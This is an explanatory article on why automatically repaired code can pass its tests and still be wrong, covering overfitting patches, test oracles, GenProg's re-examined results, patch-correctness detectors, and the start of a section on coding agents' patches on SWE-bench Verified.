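# Why automatically repaired code can compile, pass its tests and still be wrong

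## What it means for a change to keep a program's intended behaviour

Automated program repair uses software to fix faults in other software. A repair system takes a program with a known bug, proposes a patch (a change to the source code), and accepts it if the changed program passes a set of tests. GenProg, which was reported in 2012 to have repaired large C programs, built its patches from code elsewhere in the same program. Coding agents, which are language models that read a code repository, edit files and run commands in a loop, now do the same job with far more freedom. They also refactor code, which means restructuring it without changing its observable behaviour.

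Both repairs and refactorings can compile, pass every test and still be wrong. Researchers call such a repair an overfitting patch, after statistical models that fit their training data but fail on new data. They call the equivalent problem in refactoring a failure to preserve behaviour, and "logic conservation" is an informal name for avoiding both. People make the same mistakes, and *Partial Contracts Suffice* (Charalambous, Menezes and colleagues, 2026) cites an older count in which between 14.8% and 24.4% of the fixes issued after release for major operating systems were incorrect.

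### One bug, three tests, three patches

Suppose a shop gives its members 10% off any order of 100 or more. The shop's pricing code contains no discount at all:

```java
double price(double total, boolean member) {
    return total;
}
```

A compiler translates source code like this into instructions that a machine can execute, and rejects code that breaks the rules of the language. In Java it also checks types. Here `total` must hold a number and `member` a yes-or-no value, and no line may multiply one by the other. These checks catch many mistakes, but they would not catch a patch that charged members 10% of the price instead of 90%, since both results are numbers. Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026) write in *Test-Driven Approaches to Software Engineering with Large Language Models* that successful compilation alone does not establish the behaviour that a test represents.

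The shop's three tests check that a member's order of 50 costs 50, a member's order of 200 costs 180, and a non-member's order of 200 costs 200. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026), a review of 83 studies, divides a test into four parts: an input, the program under test, its output, and an oracle, which decides whether the output is right. In the shop's tests, the oracle is an assertion, a line of test code that compares the output with a stated value and makes the test fail if they differ. The scripts that run the tests and record which passed are called the harness.

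On the buggy code the member's order of 200 comes out at 200, so that test fails. It is a reproduction test: it fails while the bug is there and should pass once the bug is gone. The other two pass already and should go on passing, which makes them regression tests. Now take three patches. Patch A adds one line:

```java
    if (member && total >= 100) return total * 0.9;
```

Patch B has `total > 100` in the same place, and patch C has `total == 200`. All three compile, and all three pass the shop's tests, which are the first three rows here:

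| Order | Required price | Patch A (100 or more) | Patch B (more than 100) | Patch C (exactly 200) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50, member | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 200, member | 180 | 180 | 180 | 180 |
| 200, non-member | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| 100, member | 90 | 90 | **100** | **100** |
| 150, member | 135 | 135 | 135 | **150** |

A plausible patch passes every test used to accept it. A correct patch meets the requirement on all valid inputs and breaks nothing else. All three patches are plausible, but only A is correct, so B and C are overfitting patches. Some researchers define correctness by comparison with the reference patch, which is the fix made by the project's own developers. *ComPass* (2026), a paper on automatic patch assessment, uses this definition. The reference patch is good evidence of what the developers wanted, but a correct patch can look different. Wu, Feng and colleagues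 (2026), in *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair*, report a study in which 45 of 177 patches judged correct differed in their text from the developers' version.

The shop's oracle is easy to write because the rule fits in a sentence. For most real programs, nobody has worked out the right answers beforehand, and doing so takes a lot of work. Testers call this the oracle problem. Mughal and Bilal sort oracles by what a person could cite to defend a verdict: a written specification, a separate implementation, an earlier version of the program, the present code and its tests, criteria supplied for the occasion, a language model's general knowledge, or a crash, which needs little defence. The choice matters for repair because an oracle derived from the present code accepts whatever that code now does, so it can catch bugs introduced later but not those already there.

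### Repair and refactoring make different demands

Refactoring, as Liang and colleagues define it, aims to change a program's structure and must preserve its behaviour. A refactoring of the shop's function must therefore keep the bug that charges members full price on large orders, while a repair must fix that bug and change nothing else. Patch A is a correct repair, but it would fail as a refactoring because it changes what members pay.

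Yu, Martinez and colleagues (2018), in *Alleviating Patch Overfitting with Automatic Test Generation*, divide a program's inputs into those it handles wrongly and those it handles correctly. A repair can fail on either group. In the shop, the wrongly handled inputs are members' orders of 100 or more. Patch B fails to repair one of those totals and patch C repairs only one, which Yu and colleagues call incomplete fixing. Their other category is regression introduction, where a patch makes the program mishandle inputs it used to handle correctly. For example, a patch that discounts members' orders from 60 upwards passes all three tests, but a member with an order of 75 now pays 67.50 instead of 75.

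Charalambous and colleagues state the two demands as relations between an old version *f* and a new version *g*. Full equivalence, the standard for a refactoring, requires *f* and *g* to finish on the same inputs and *f*(*x*) = *g*(*x*) for every input *x*, old bugs included. Conditional equivalence requires *f*(*x*) = *g*(*x*) only where the old result already had the property worth preserving. The new version may differ elsewhere, because a fix has to change some results. Patches B and C both satisfy conditional equivalence, but so does the buggy function with no change at all. A repair must also behave as the shop wants on the bad inputs, and somebody has to establish that separately.

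Both relations also depend on which behaviour counts. Charalambous and colleagues give the example of a function that trims a box by a fixed margin. The old version trims only the width, and the new one also trims the height. A comparison of the whole box shows a difference, but a caller that reads only the width gets the same answer as before. *Functionally Equivalent or Not?* (2026) therefore ties every claim of equivalence to explicit choices about which inputs are admissible, which outputs to compare, what to assume about outside systems, and how to treat runs that take too long. The shop would have to decide, for example, whether a refund with a negative total is a valid order and whether log file entries count as behaviour. Two engineers who decide these points differently can disagree about whether a change is a refactoring, even if both understand the code correctly.

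### Why no finite set of tests settles the matter

The most obvious obstacle is the number of inputs. Dijkstra (1970), in *Notes on Structured Programming*, considered a machine at his university that multiplied pairs of 27-bit integers. At some tens of microseconds each, trying all 2<sup>54</sup> pairs would have taken more than 10,000 years. He concluded that testing can reveal bugs but can never prove that there are none. At a billion multiplications a second, the same job would now take about seven months, but trying every pair of 64-bit integers, the ordinary size today, would take some 10<sup>22</sup> years.

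The discount function is small enough to run on every input. Orders of up to 1,000 in whole cents, with and without membership, make about 200,000 inputs, which a laptop can run in less than a second. But to check the results, someone has to know the correct price for each input, and a reliable way of computing those prices would itself be a correct discount function.

No tool can correctly decide, for every pair of programs, whether they behave the same way. This follows from a theorem that Henry Rice published in 1953. It says that if some programs have a property that depends on what they do, not on how their text looks, and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property. Equivalence to a given program is such a property. Suppose the shop's pricing function first runs some program Q and then returns the correct price. This function is equivalent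 to the correct one exactly when Q finishes. A tool that always judged equivalence correctly could therefore tell whether any program finishes, and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can do that.

Rice's theorem rules out a tool that correctly decides equivalence for all pairs of programs, but it allows one that proves equivalence for many pairs and returns no answer for the rest. Charalambous and colleagues built a checker that produced no false proofs on a published set of C program pairs and found nine pairs that the set had wrongly labelled as equivalent. Tools can also prove that code meets a formal specification, if someone has written one.

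Most projects have neither, and settle for approximate agreement. In *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors* (2026) two functions count as equivalent if they disagree on no more than a small share of inputs drawn from some stated population. A random sample can support a claim of that sort, and the strength of the support is simple to work out. Let a fault affect a share *p* of inputs, and let *N* tests draw their inputs independently and at random. Each test misses the fault with probability 1 − *p*, so all of them miss it with probability

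(1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>.

If a fault affects one input in 10,000, a thousand tests will miss it about 90% of the time, and reducing that chance to 1% takes about 46,000 tests. Targeting tests at the likely fault helps more than running more of them. Paul McKenney's textbook *Is Parallel Programming Hard, And, If So, What Can You Do About It?* (2017) gives the example of a failure that occurs in 1% of runs. It takes 458 runs to have 99% confidence of seeing the failure, but only 13 with a targeted test that raises the failure rate to 30%.

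The two bad discount patches fall at opposite ends of this scale. Patch C is wrong on about 45% of the 200,000 orders, and ten random tests would miss the fault about once in 400 attempts. Patch B is wrong only on a member's order of exactly 100, and a thousand random tests would miss the fault 99.5% of the time. One test at exactly 100, which any experienced tester would think of, catches both. The share *p* depends on where the inputs come from. If the shop prices its goods in round numbers, orders of exactly 100 may be common, and Patch B's fault could affect customers every day.

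People choose the tests in real suites rather than sampling them at random, so the formula gives neither a lower nor an upper bound for those suites. Testers sometimes choose boundary cases but often choose typical inputs. In *Beyond Coverage and Mutation*, Shi, Luo and colleagues (2026) examined 14,320 tests that four language models wrote for 895 complex Java functions. The tests tried missing values in 34.8% of the cases where they were relevant, negative numbers in 23.8% and empty inputs in 38.8%. Shi and colleagues compare this with the "happy-path bias" that earlier researchers had found in tests written by people.

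The formula also assumes that the fault has nothing to do with the tests. Automated repair violates this assumption, probably a more serious departure from the formula than the previous one, because a repair system searches for a patch that passes these particular tests. Patch C is the kind of patch such a search can find. If each wrong candidate has a one in twenty chance of passing, and the system tries a hundred independent ones, the probability that at least one passes is above 99%. Wu and colleagues report that for SPR and Prophet, two repair systems of the 2010s, wrong patches that passed the tests outnumbered correct ones by orders of magnitude.

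In *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* (2015), Smith, Barr and colleagues objected to judging patches by the same tests used to generate them. The remedy is to hold back a test that the repair system can neither see nor run while it works. Wu and colleagues point out that hiding the test's text is not enough, because a system that learns only whether each attempt passed can still use that result to guide its search.

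### Running a line and checking it

Developers often judge a test suite by its line coverage, the share of the program's lines that the tests execute. The shop's buggy function has one line, so any test gives it full coverage. The missing discount does not lower the score, because coverage counts only the code that exists. Patch B still gets an order of exactly 100 wrong, even though its tests run every line and take every condition both ways. The tests also meet the stricter criterion that the aviation standard DO-178C sets for the most critical airborne software, which requires showing that each condition can change the outcome on its own.

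Mutation testing measures more directly whether the tests would catch a fault. A tool makes many copies of the program, called mutants, each with one small deliberate fault, and runs the tests on every copy. The mutation score is the share of mutants on which at least one test fails. For example, changing `>=` to `>` in patch A, a typical mutation, produces patch B. All three tests pass on patch B, so the developer learns that the suite needs a test at the boundary.

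*Covered Is Not Checked* (Rahman, Canbaz and Hossain, 2026) studied eleven Java projects to measure how often tests run code without checking it. The projects had 51,382 branch outcomes, where a branch outcome is one of the two ways a decision in the code can go. The researchers forced each outcome that the tests had covered to go the other way, and for 18% of them no test failed. In one example, a method reports whether two intervals touch without overlapping, and its test tries a touching pair and an overlapping pair. When the researchers forced the "do they touch?" condition to be true for the overlapping pair, the "do they overlap?" condition still prevented the wrong answer, so the test passed. Testing a pair of intervals that are far apart exposes the change, although it covers no new branch outcome.

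An undetected outcome does not always indicate a weakness in the tests. Of the 22 that Rahman and colleagues inspected, about a third left the program's results unchanged, so there was nothing for a test to catch. Half could be detected only with a new input, not with stronger assertions on the existing ones.

Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?*, had 11 language models write 101,123 tests for 318 Java methods with known bugs, some from the fixed code and some from the buggy code. Coverage and mutation scores gave a useful indication of which models' tests would catch the real bug when the models worked from fixed code. Repair starts from buggy code, and there coverage was unreliable. Mutation testing did not apply, because it needs a suite that passes at the outset, and a test that exposes the bug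 fails on buggy code.

### Four ways a wrong change passes

A wrong change goes undetected when no test tries an input that would reveal the error, no assertion checks the effect that is wrong, the expected result is itself wrong or undecided, or the harness does not run the tests properly. Several of these can apply to the same patch, but they need different remedies.

Patches B and C pass because the test inputs don't include an order of 100 or 150. The suite's expected prices are right and its assertions compare the right thing. More inputs help in this case, provided that something can supply the expected outputs. For a refactoring, the original program can supply them, which makes it attractive to fuzz the new code against the old with large numbers of generated inputs.

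Testing more inputs does not help if no assertion checks the effect that a patch breaks. If a patch sets every price correctly but also wipes the customer's loyalty points, a test that checks only the price will pass at every possible total. Vera-Pérez, Danglot and colleagues (2018), in *A Comprehensive Study of Pseudo-tested Methods*, looked for extreme cases of this in 21 Java projects by deleting the whole body of one method at a time. Of the 28,808 methods that the tests executed, 2,540 (9%) could be emptied without any test failing. One group of these methods copied data to two output streams. The test compared the streams with each other, so it still passed when the method was emptied and both streams were empty. In another project, the test called a method on a list of word pairs but asserted nothing about the answers. When the researchers added the assertion, the first pair in the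 list turned out to be wrong.

The developers of three of these projects reviewed 101 such methods and thought only 30 were worth more testing. Leaving the other 71 as they were is reasonable when the people who edit the code know what it is for, but less so when a repair system accepts any change that passes the tests.

An expected result in a test can be wrong because somebody misread the requirement. If the shop's tester takes "100 or more" to mean "over 100" and writes a test that expects a member's order of 100 to cost 100, patch B passes and patch A fails. An expected result can also be wrong because a tool copied it from the faulty program. Test generators commonly assert whatever the current code does, so a generator run on the shop's buggy function would assert that a member's order of 150 costs 150.

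Yu and colleagues encountered this problem when they added generated tests to a Java repair system, on a benchmark of 224 bugs. They discarded generated tests that contradicted the hand-written ones. The added tests reduced newly introduced damage for 16 of the 19 bugs where it had occurred. According to Wu and colleagues' summary, incomplete fixes improved in two cases and got worse in two. Tests generated from the old behaviour preserve it even on the inputs where it needs repair.

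Sometimes the intended behaviour is not settled, as with the shop's rule, which leaves open whether the 100 includes delivery. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025) treats software engineering as partly a social process in which engineers may differ about the right result. In a study that Wu and colleagues describe, 35 professional developers judged 189 machine-made patches, with five developers judging each patch, and all five agreed on 118 of them.

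A faulty harness undermines even the claim that a patch is plausible. The shop's script might skip a renamed test file, or base its result on the last command it ran, which prints a summary and always succeeds. Any patch would then pass. Wu and colleagues recommend that a harness keep its logs and the name and outcome of every test, so that a skipped test cannot be mistaken for a passed one. The harness can also depend on the patched program. In some of the GenProg experiments, the program under repair was the PHP interpreter, and the harness used the patched interpreter to help determine whether its own tests had passed.

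## GenProg's repairs and their re-examination

In 2012 Le Goues, Dewey-Vogt and colleagues reported in *A Systematic Study of Automated Program Repair* that GenProg had repaired 55 of 105 bugs in eight open-source C programs, including PHP, for an average of $7.32 in rented computing time per repair. The study was then the largest test of automated repair. Three years later a group at MIT re-ran the archived patches and found correct ones for only two of the bugs. Much of the gap came from how the tests were run, and the rest from program behavior that the tests didn't check.

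### How GenProg searches for a repair

GenProg starts from the program's source code, its reproduction tests and its regression tests. It searches for a list of edits that makes every test pass. The tests are its only information about what the program should do.

The first step, fault localisation, narrows down where to edit. GenProg records which statements each test executes. A statement gets a weight of 1.0 if only failing tests execute it, 0.1 if both failing and passing tests execute it, and 0 if no test executes it. GenProg then picks places to edit at random, favouring those with higher weights.

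At the chosen place, GenProg deletes the statement, inserts another before it, or replaces it with another, each with equal probability. It copies the new statement from elsewhere in the same program, choosing among statements that at least one test executes and whose variables exist at the new location. Le Goues and colleagues justify this with the intuition that "programs contain the seeds of their own repairs", since a programmer who forgot a check in one place has often written it in another. The rule also keeps most candidates compilable. In an earlier version of GenProg, 32% of them failed to compile, and in this one fewer than 10% did. But the rule narrows the range of repairs. GenProg could fix the shop's missing discount only if a suitable discount statement already existed elsewhere in the shop's code.

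The search itself is a form of genetic programming, which borrows the ideas of mutation, recombination and selection from biology:

1. GenProg creates 40 candidate patches, each with one random edit.
2. It scores each candidate by the tests it passes, and a test that failed on the original program counts double. To save time it runs all of those tests but only a random tenth of the others. Candidates with the best possible score on this sample then face the full suite.
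3. It selects parents, favouring high scores, and pairs them up. For each pair it joins the two lists of edits end to end and drops each edit with probability one half, so that the offspring mix edits from both parents.
4. It adds one more random edit to every parent and offspring, and returns to step 2.

GenProg stops at the first candidate that passes every test, or gives up after ten generations or 12 hours.

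Le Goues and colleagues collected their 105 bugs by searching the programs' version histories for developers' changes that had made a failing test pass. The eight programs, which included Python, the compression tool gzip and the image library libtiff, together had 5.1 million lines of code and 10,193 tests. The researchers ran ten searches in parallel for each bug, and a successful repair took 96 minutes on average. When they let every search run to its end, they got 318 distinct patches for the 55 bugs.

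The GenProg researchers compared two patches in detail with the developers' own fixes and left a study of patch quality to future work. They also wrote that developers must inspect and validate the patches before using them. The figure of 55 was therefore the number of bugs with a plausible patch, but many readers took it for the number of bugs fixed.

### Re-running the archived patches

The GenProg team had published its patches, tests and scripts, so others could check them. Qi, Long and colleagues did so in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (2015). They applied each patch, recompiled the program, ran it on the test inputs and compared its output with the correct output. They did the same for two related systems, RSRepair, which uses random search instead of GenProg's genetic search, and AE, which tries to avoid testing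 equivalent patches twice. For RSRepair they examined only the first five patches for each bug.

| | GenProg | RSRepair | AE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bugs reported as repaired | 55 of 105 | 24 of 24 | 54 of 105 |
| Patches re-examined | 414 | 120 | 54 |
| Plausible patches | 110 | 44 | 27 |
| Plausible patches that only remove functionality | 104 | 37 | 22 |
| Correct patches | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Bugs with a correct patch | 2 | 2 | 3 |

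Of the 414 GenProg patches, 304 gave a wrong output on at least one input in the test suite they had passed, so the drop to 110 is not due to overfitting. For 37 of the 55 bugs, no reported patch was even plausible.

For libtiff, the cause was a weak output check. Of its 78 test scripts, 73 checked only the exit code, a number a program returns when it ends, which by convention is 0 if all went well. A patched image tool could write a garbled picture, exit normally and pass. GenProg accepted 155 libtiff patches on this basis, and 137 of them were implausible. As far as Qi and colleagues could tell, libtiff's own developers wrote these scripts.

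In the PHP experiments, the script that ran each test was written in PHP and run by the patched interpreter. A patch that damaged the interpreter could therefore make the script end early and report success. A crash could also count as a pass. The operating system returned one number for each finished command, with the exit code in the upper bits and other information in the lowest eight. The harness discarded the lowest eight bits and accepted the patch if the rest was 0, which it could be after a crash. Le Goues and colleagues had reported repairs for 28 PHP bugs. When Qi and colleagues ran the tests properly, only 29 patches, for five of those bugs, passed them all.

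Five of GenProg's 110 plausible patches were correct, and they fixed two bugs. Deciding which patches were correct depends on judgement, and the judges had a stake in the result because Long and Rinard had built competing repair systems. But for every plausible patch they called wrong, Qi and colleagues wrote a new test that exposes the fault and that anyone can run. Each patch they called correct behaves like the developers' fix. One of the two patches that Le Goues and colleagues had examined in detail is among the five correct ones. The other came from a run in which people had told GenProg where to edit and which statements to use.

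In 36 of the benchmark's 105 cases, the developers had deliberately changed what the program did, so there was no bug to repair. *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation Systems* (Long and Rinard, 2016) reports that GenProg correctly repaired one of the remaining 69.

### Kali, a repair tool that only removes code

As the table shows, 104 of GenProg's 110 plausible patches, however complicated they looked, amounted to deleting one statement or block, or to inserting a `return` or `exit` that cut a function short. Qi and colleagues explain that often only one test exercises the feature that contains the bug, and that test fails. A patch that disables the feature removes the failure, and no other test fails because none depends on the feature. This is the same missing-input problem as in patches B and C, on a larger scale.

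Some of these deletions were harmful. In one libtiff bug, a check against integer overflow was triggering when it shouldn't. The patches removed the check, which reopened a known security hole that could let a remote attacker run code. Patches to gzip broke ordinary decompression.

To find out how much copying and recombining code had contributed, Qi and colleagues built Kali, which only removes functionality. It forces an `if` to take the same branch every time, inserts a `return`, or deletes a statement. It tries these changes on the 500 most suspicious statements, which gives fewer than 1,700 candidates per bug, while the older systems appear to have had tens of thousands. With the harness repaired, Kali found plausible patches for 27 of the 105 bugs and correct patches for three, compared with 18 and two for GenProg. On this benchmark, GenProg's more elaborate search had no measurable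 advantage over removing functionality.

Kali's correct patches are for bugs where removing functionality is the right fix. In two of the three cases, the developers had also simply deleted an `if` statement. Qi and colleagues did not recommend Kali as a repair tool, but they thought its wrong patches could help a developer find the bug. By their classification, 13 of the 24 plausible but incorrect Kali repairs changed the same line as the developers' fix.

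Qi and colleagues tested whether GenProg would do better with stronger tests. They repaired the harness, added a test to expose each wrong patch, and ran GenProg again on the same bugs. It produced 13 new patches for two bugs, all of them wrong. After they added two more tests, it produced none. With the stronger tests, GenProg produced no patch instead of a wrong one, which is safer for the user but leaves the bug unrepaired.

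They offer two explanations. One is that GenProg could not build the right patches. SPR, one of the systems from the MIT group, can construct correct patches for 20 of the 105 cases, and GenProg can construct only three of those patches. The other is that the scores gave the search almost no guidance. Most of the bugs have a single failing test, so there is no intermediate score to show that a candidate is getting closer to a fix. Without intermediate scores, a genetic search is little better than a random one, and the RSRepair paper had already reported that random search found patches faster.

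Qi and colleagues also cite a similar result from a separate evaluation of GenProg, Kali and a third tool, Nopol, on 224 Java bugs. The evaluators inspected 42 plausible patches and found only eight that were undoubtedly correct. In its publication list on the squaresLab website, the GenProg team now asks researchers to use a newer dataset, ManyBugs, for future experiments.

### Overfitting by novices and by larger searches

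In a 2015 study, Smith and colleagues, including Claire Le Goues, one of GenProg's creators, objected to judging patches by the tests used to make them. They repaired small programs with one set of tests and judged the results with an independent set. When a program already passed most of its tests, the tools were as likely to break tests as to fix them.

Smith and colleagues also compared the tools with novice programmers, whose patches overfitted too. The tools did no worse than the novices. Because the study used small programs and beginners, its results give little evidence of how often professional developers overfit. Wu and colleagues add that, in this study, using better tests during repair improved the results on the independent tests, but trimming patches to their essential edits did not eliminate overfitting.

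A team that included Lo and Le Goues reported in *Overfitting in Semantics-Based Automated Program Repair* (2018) that overfitting also occurs in tools that work out a patch by logical analysis of the code, rather than by copying old statements as GenProg does. Long and Rinard measured how common plausible but wrong patches are when a system can build better ones. They studied SPR and its successor Prophet on the 69 real bugs, varying the number of statements the systems could edit and the kinds of edit they could make.

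SPR can write new conditions, which in their basic form compare a variable with a value that the variable held during a failing test. The `total == 200` in patch C is one of these, because 200 is the total in the shop's failing test. Such a condition makes it easy to pass the test but usually expresses the intended rule poorly.

Correct patches were rare. Even with every extension switched on, the systems could construct one for only 24 of the 69 bugs, and usually only one per bug. Basic SPR, limited to 12 hours per bug, found 2,558 plausible patches for the 11 of these bugs that are in programs other than PHP. Eight were correct, or about one in 320. For the 13 PHP bugs, it found 197 plausible patches, of which 15 were correct, or about one in 13. Long and Rinard attribute the difference to PHP's test suite, which has 8,471 tests, while none of the other programs has more than 773.

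The systems did worse when they could search a larger set of possible patches. When Long and Rinard let SPR use `<` and `>` in its conditions, which a rule like the shop's requires, the number of plausible patches for bugs outside PHP rose from 2,558 to 10,823, while the number of correct ones found fell from eight to six. A larger search takes longer to test and turns up more wrong patches that pass the tests before it reaches the correct one. The first plausible patch from Prophet's basic version was correct for ten of the PHP bugs, compared with four when it used the largest search space.

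But Prophet also shows that a system can choose well among patches that all pass the tests. It ranks candidates with a statistical model of human fixes and tests the most promising first. In the basic search space, which contains correct patches for 19 of the bugs, Prophet's first plausible patch was correct for 15 of them. The first plausible patch from SPR, which uses hand-written ranking rules, was correct for 11. ClearView, an earlier system, got its extra information from invariants learned during normal runs.

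### Programs that look for overfitting patches

After the search, information beyond the tests can also help sort the plausible patches into right and wrong. Researchers have built many programs for this, usually called overfitting detectors or patch correctness assessment tools.

DiffTGen compares a patched program with a reference version. It generates inputs to find one on which the two versions behave differently, then relies on an oracle to decide whether the difference is a fault. If patch A were the reference for patch B, an order of exactly 100 would be such an input, because one version would give 90 and the other 100. According to Wu and colleagues, DiffTGen found fault-revealing tests for 39 of 79 patches. This is not a detection rate, because the 79 were patches that might be wrong, and nobody had established how many were.

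Random testing with ground truth (RGT) judges patches against the developers' fix. *Automated Patch Assessment for Program Repair at Scale* (2019) explains the method. A test generator runs on the fixed program and records its outputs as the expected results, and a patch that fails any of the resulting tests is probably overfitting. Wu and colleagues give the results for 638 patches to Java programs. Earlier researchers had labelled 381 of these as overfitting, and RGT caught 274 of them, or 72%. DiffTGen, with different settings and a shorter time limit, caught 143 of the same 381. RGT also flagged 16 of the 257 patches that earlier researchers had labelled correct. On inspection, ten of those labels turned out to be wrong, and the other six flags were false alarms.

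A method that needs the developers' fix can grade repair tools on old bugs, but it cannot help with a bug that nobody has fixed yet. PatchDiff later applied the same idea to patches from coding agents.

PATCH-SIM works without a reference. It relies on the premise that a good repair changes what happens in failing runs and leaves passing runs mostly unchanged. A patch that disables a feature should therefore be detectable because it changes runs that used to pass, provided some test exercises the feature. The method also generates new inputs to get more runs to compare. It has no oracle for these inputs, so a companion heuristic, TEST-SIM, classifies each new run as likely to pass or fail based on which existing runs it resembles. Together they rejected 62 of 110 overfitting patches and kept all 29 correct ones.

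Despite its earlier perfect score on correct patches, PATCH-SIM rejected 16 of 194 developer-written patches in the same study, because a correct fix sometimes changes the execution path of runs that already worked. When other researchers tested it on patches from a newer repair tool, it rejected 3 of 10 correct patches and 210 of 493 overfitting ones.

Catching wrong patches does not by itself produce more correct repairs, either. Removing a wrong patch helps only if the tool can also find a correct one. Wu and colleagues describe a comparison across ten repair tools in which the top-ranked patch was correct in 176 cases before filtering and in 127 after PATCH-SIM removed the patches it classified as incorrect. Opad, which looks for crashes and memory errors, rejected 321 of 427 overfitting patches, but adding it to SPR produced only one more correct repair.

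All these figures depend on someone's judgment of which patches are correct, and often that person had built one of the tools being compared. *On Reliability of Patch Correctness Assessment* (2018) therefore used outside judges, the 35 professional developers mentioned earlier. All five developers who judged a patch agreed on 118 of the 189 patches (62%). Even fairly accurate judges would disagree this often. If each developer independently gave the wrong answer on 9% of patches, all five would agree about 62% of the time. The majority verdicts mostly matched the labels given by the tools' creators, so those labels were less biased than one might have feared. However, none of the 35 had worked on the programs, and a majority of outsiders can miss a requirement that only the maintainers know.

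The same 189 patches were also used to test automatic labelling. DiffTGen flagged 27 of them and Randoop, a general-purpose test generator, flagged 31. Together they flagged 51 patches, with only seven flagged by both, so passing one generator's tests is weak evidence that a patch is correct.

### Detectors against random selection

More recent detectors learn from examples. *ComPass*, the 2026 paper discussed earlier, first teaches a language model to recognise code that looks different but behaves alike, then trains it on labelled patches. It reports 88.35% accuracy on 2,274 plausible patches from more than 30 repair tools. In *On the Effectiveness of Code Representation in Deep Learning-Based Automated Patch Correctness Assessment*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained over 500 models on a benchmark of the same size. The models filtered out up to 87.09% of the overfitting patches.

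These results come from pools of patches that researchers gathered from many sources, and the proportion of correct patches in a pool affects the results. The precision and recall that *ComPass* reports imply that about half of its patches were correct. Repair tools produce a much lower proportion. *Unveiling Practical Shortcomings of Patch Overfitting Detection Techniques* (Williams, Avraam and colleagues, 2026) used a set of patches from ten tools run on the same machines with the same time limit. Only 129 of the 819 plausible patches were correct, so a detector that rejected every patch would be 84% accurate but would approve no correct patches. A detector that judged 88% of each kind correctly, as ComPass roughly does, would approve about 114 correct patches and about 83 wrong ones, so some 42% of the patches it approved would be wrong.

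Williams and colleagues therefore asked how many patches a developer has to read before reaching a correct one, and compared the detectors with a developer who picks at random. If a bug has *N* plausible patches, *K* of them correct, and the developer reads *n* different ones, the probability of seeing at least one correct patch is

Pr(*X* ≥ 1) = 1 − C(*N* − *K*, *n*) / C(*N*, *n*),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. The fraction is the probability that all *n* picks are wrong. Take six patches, two of them correct, and a developer who reads two. There are C(6, 2) = 15 possible pairs, and C(4, 2) = 6 of them contain only wrong patches, so the probability of success is 1 − 6/15 = 0.6. A third patch raises it to 0.8, a fourth to 0.93, and a fifth makes success certain.

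The main benchmark for the detectors was the number of random picks needed for at least a 95% chance of success, which is five in this example. A detector's count was the number of wrong patches it approved plus one. If it rejected every correct patch for a bug, it failed on that bug.

Williams and colleagues started with six detectors but dropped one, MIPI, from this comparison because it crashed on more than half of the 819 patches. Random selection did at least as well as the other five on 71% to 96% of the 45 bugs that had a correct patch, depending on the detector. Those 45 include 16 bugs for which every plausible patch was correct, so a detector could at best tie with a random pick. The last column below excludes those 16.

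| Detector | What it uses | Random at least as good, all 45 bugs | Random at least as good, 29 bugs with both kinds of patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues' tool | How natural the code looks | 32 (71%) | 16 (55%) |
| LLM4PatchCorrect | A language model's verdict | 34 (76%) | 18 (62%) |
| Invalidator | Extra runs of the program | 37 (82%) | 21 (72%) |
| Tian and colleagues' tool | A classifier trained on labelled patches | 38 (84%) | 22 (76%) |
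| FIXCHECK | Checks while the program runs | 43 (96%) | 27 (93%) |

Yang and colleagues' tool beat random selection on 13 of the 29 mixed bugs, tied on seven and lost on nine. The counting rule also puts the detectors at a disadvantage, because it assumes that the developer reads every wrong patch the detector approved before reaching a right one. It is therefore too strong to say that random selection beats the detectors. But a detector takes time to run, so it should clearly beat random selection, and none of these did. With random selection, the median bug took three patches, and no detector lowered that number.

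The detectors failed in opposite ways. LLM4PatchCorrect rejected 87% of the overfitting patches but also 55% of the correct ones, and for 21 of the 45 bugs it left the developer with no correct patch. Invalidator kept 92% of the correct patches but let through 65% of the overfitting ones. Williams and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches, but their study did not test this.

The comparison gives random selection an advantage it would lack in practice, because the formula assumes that a correct patch exists and that the developer will recognise it. All the patches were wrong for 47 of the 92 bugs with plausible patches, and the comparison leaves those bugs out. A developer picking at random would read all of those patches without finding a correct one, and a detector that rejected them all would save that work. The 35 developers also often disagreed about whether a patch was correct.

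### Whether this carries over to coding agents

The comparison used two sets of patches for Java bugs from Defects4J, a standard research collection. The 819 patches in the first set came from ten tools that predate language models, several of which, such as TBar and Avatar, fill in fixed repair templates. The 170 patches in the second set came from RepairLLaMA, a language model trained further for program repair. Neither set includes patches from a coding agent.

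The RepairLLaMA patches are closer than the other set to what agents write, and the detectors did worse on them. On a measure that gives credit only for recognising both correct and overfitting patches, no detector did significantly better than chance. Yang and colleagues' tool missed 77% of RepairLLaMA's overfitting patches, compared with 51% of the older tools'. Williams and colleagues suspect this is because code written by a language model looks natural whether or not it is correct. If so, the problem should be at least as bad with the fluent code of current agents, though one model and 170 patches are weak evidence for that.

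Among agents, the random baseline applies only to those that produce several candidate patches for the same bug. Many agents produce a single patch, so the developer has nothing to select from and needs to know whether that patch is correct. Agents' patches can also span several files, while the detectors have mostly been tested on small edits. Wu and colleagues conclude that a detector calibrated on small edits needs to be tested again before anyone relies on it for agents' patches.

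## Coding agents' solved issues on SWE-bench Verified

From August 2024 until early 2026, AI companies routinely announced new models with a score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues (bug reports or requests) filed with open-source Python projects. The score is the share of issues an agent "resolved", meaning that its patches passed the benchmark's tests. Researchers have since re-examined thousands of these patches and, as with GenProg, found wrong patches that passed. They also found tests that reject correct patches.

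### How the benchmark decides

SWE-bench, the parent collection, has 2,294 tasks from 12 Python repositories. Each task pairs an issue with the pull request that resolved it, which is the set of changes, including tests, that a developer submitted to the project. The agent gets the issue text and the code from before the fix. When it submits a patch, the harness adds the pull request's tests and runs the test files that the pull request changed. These files contain at least one reproduction test and usually some regression tests, and the patch must pass them all.

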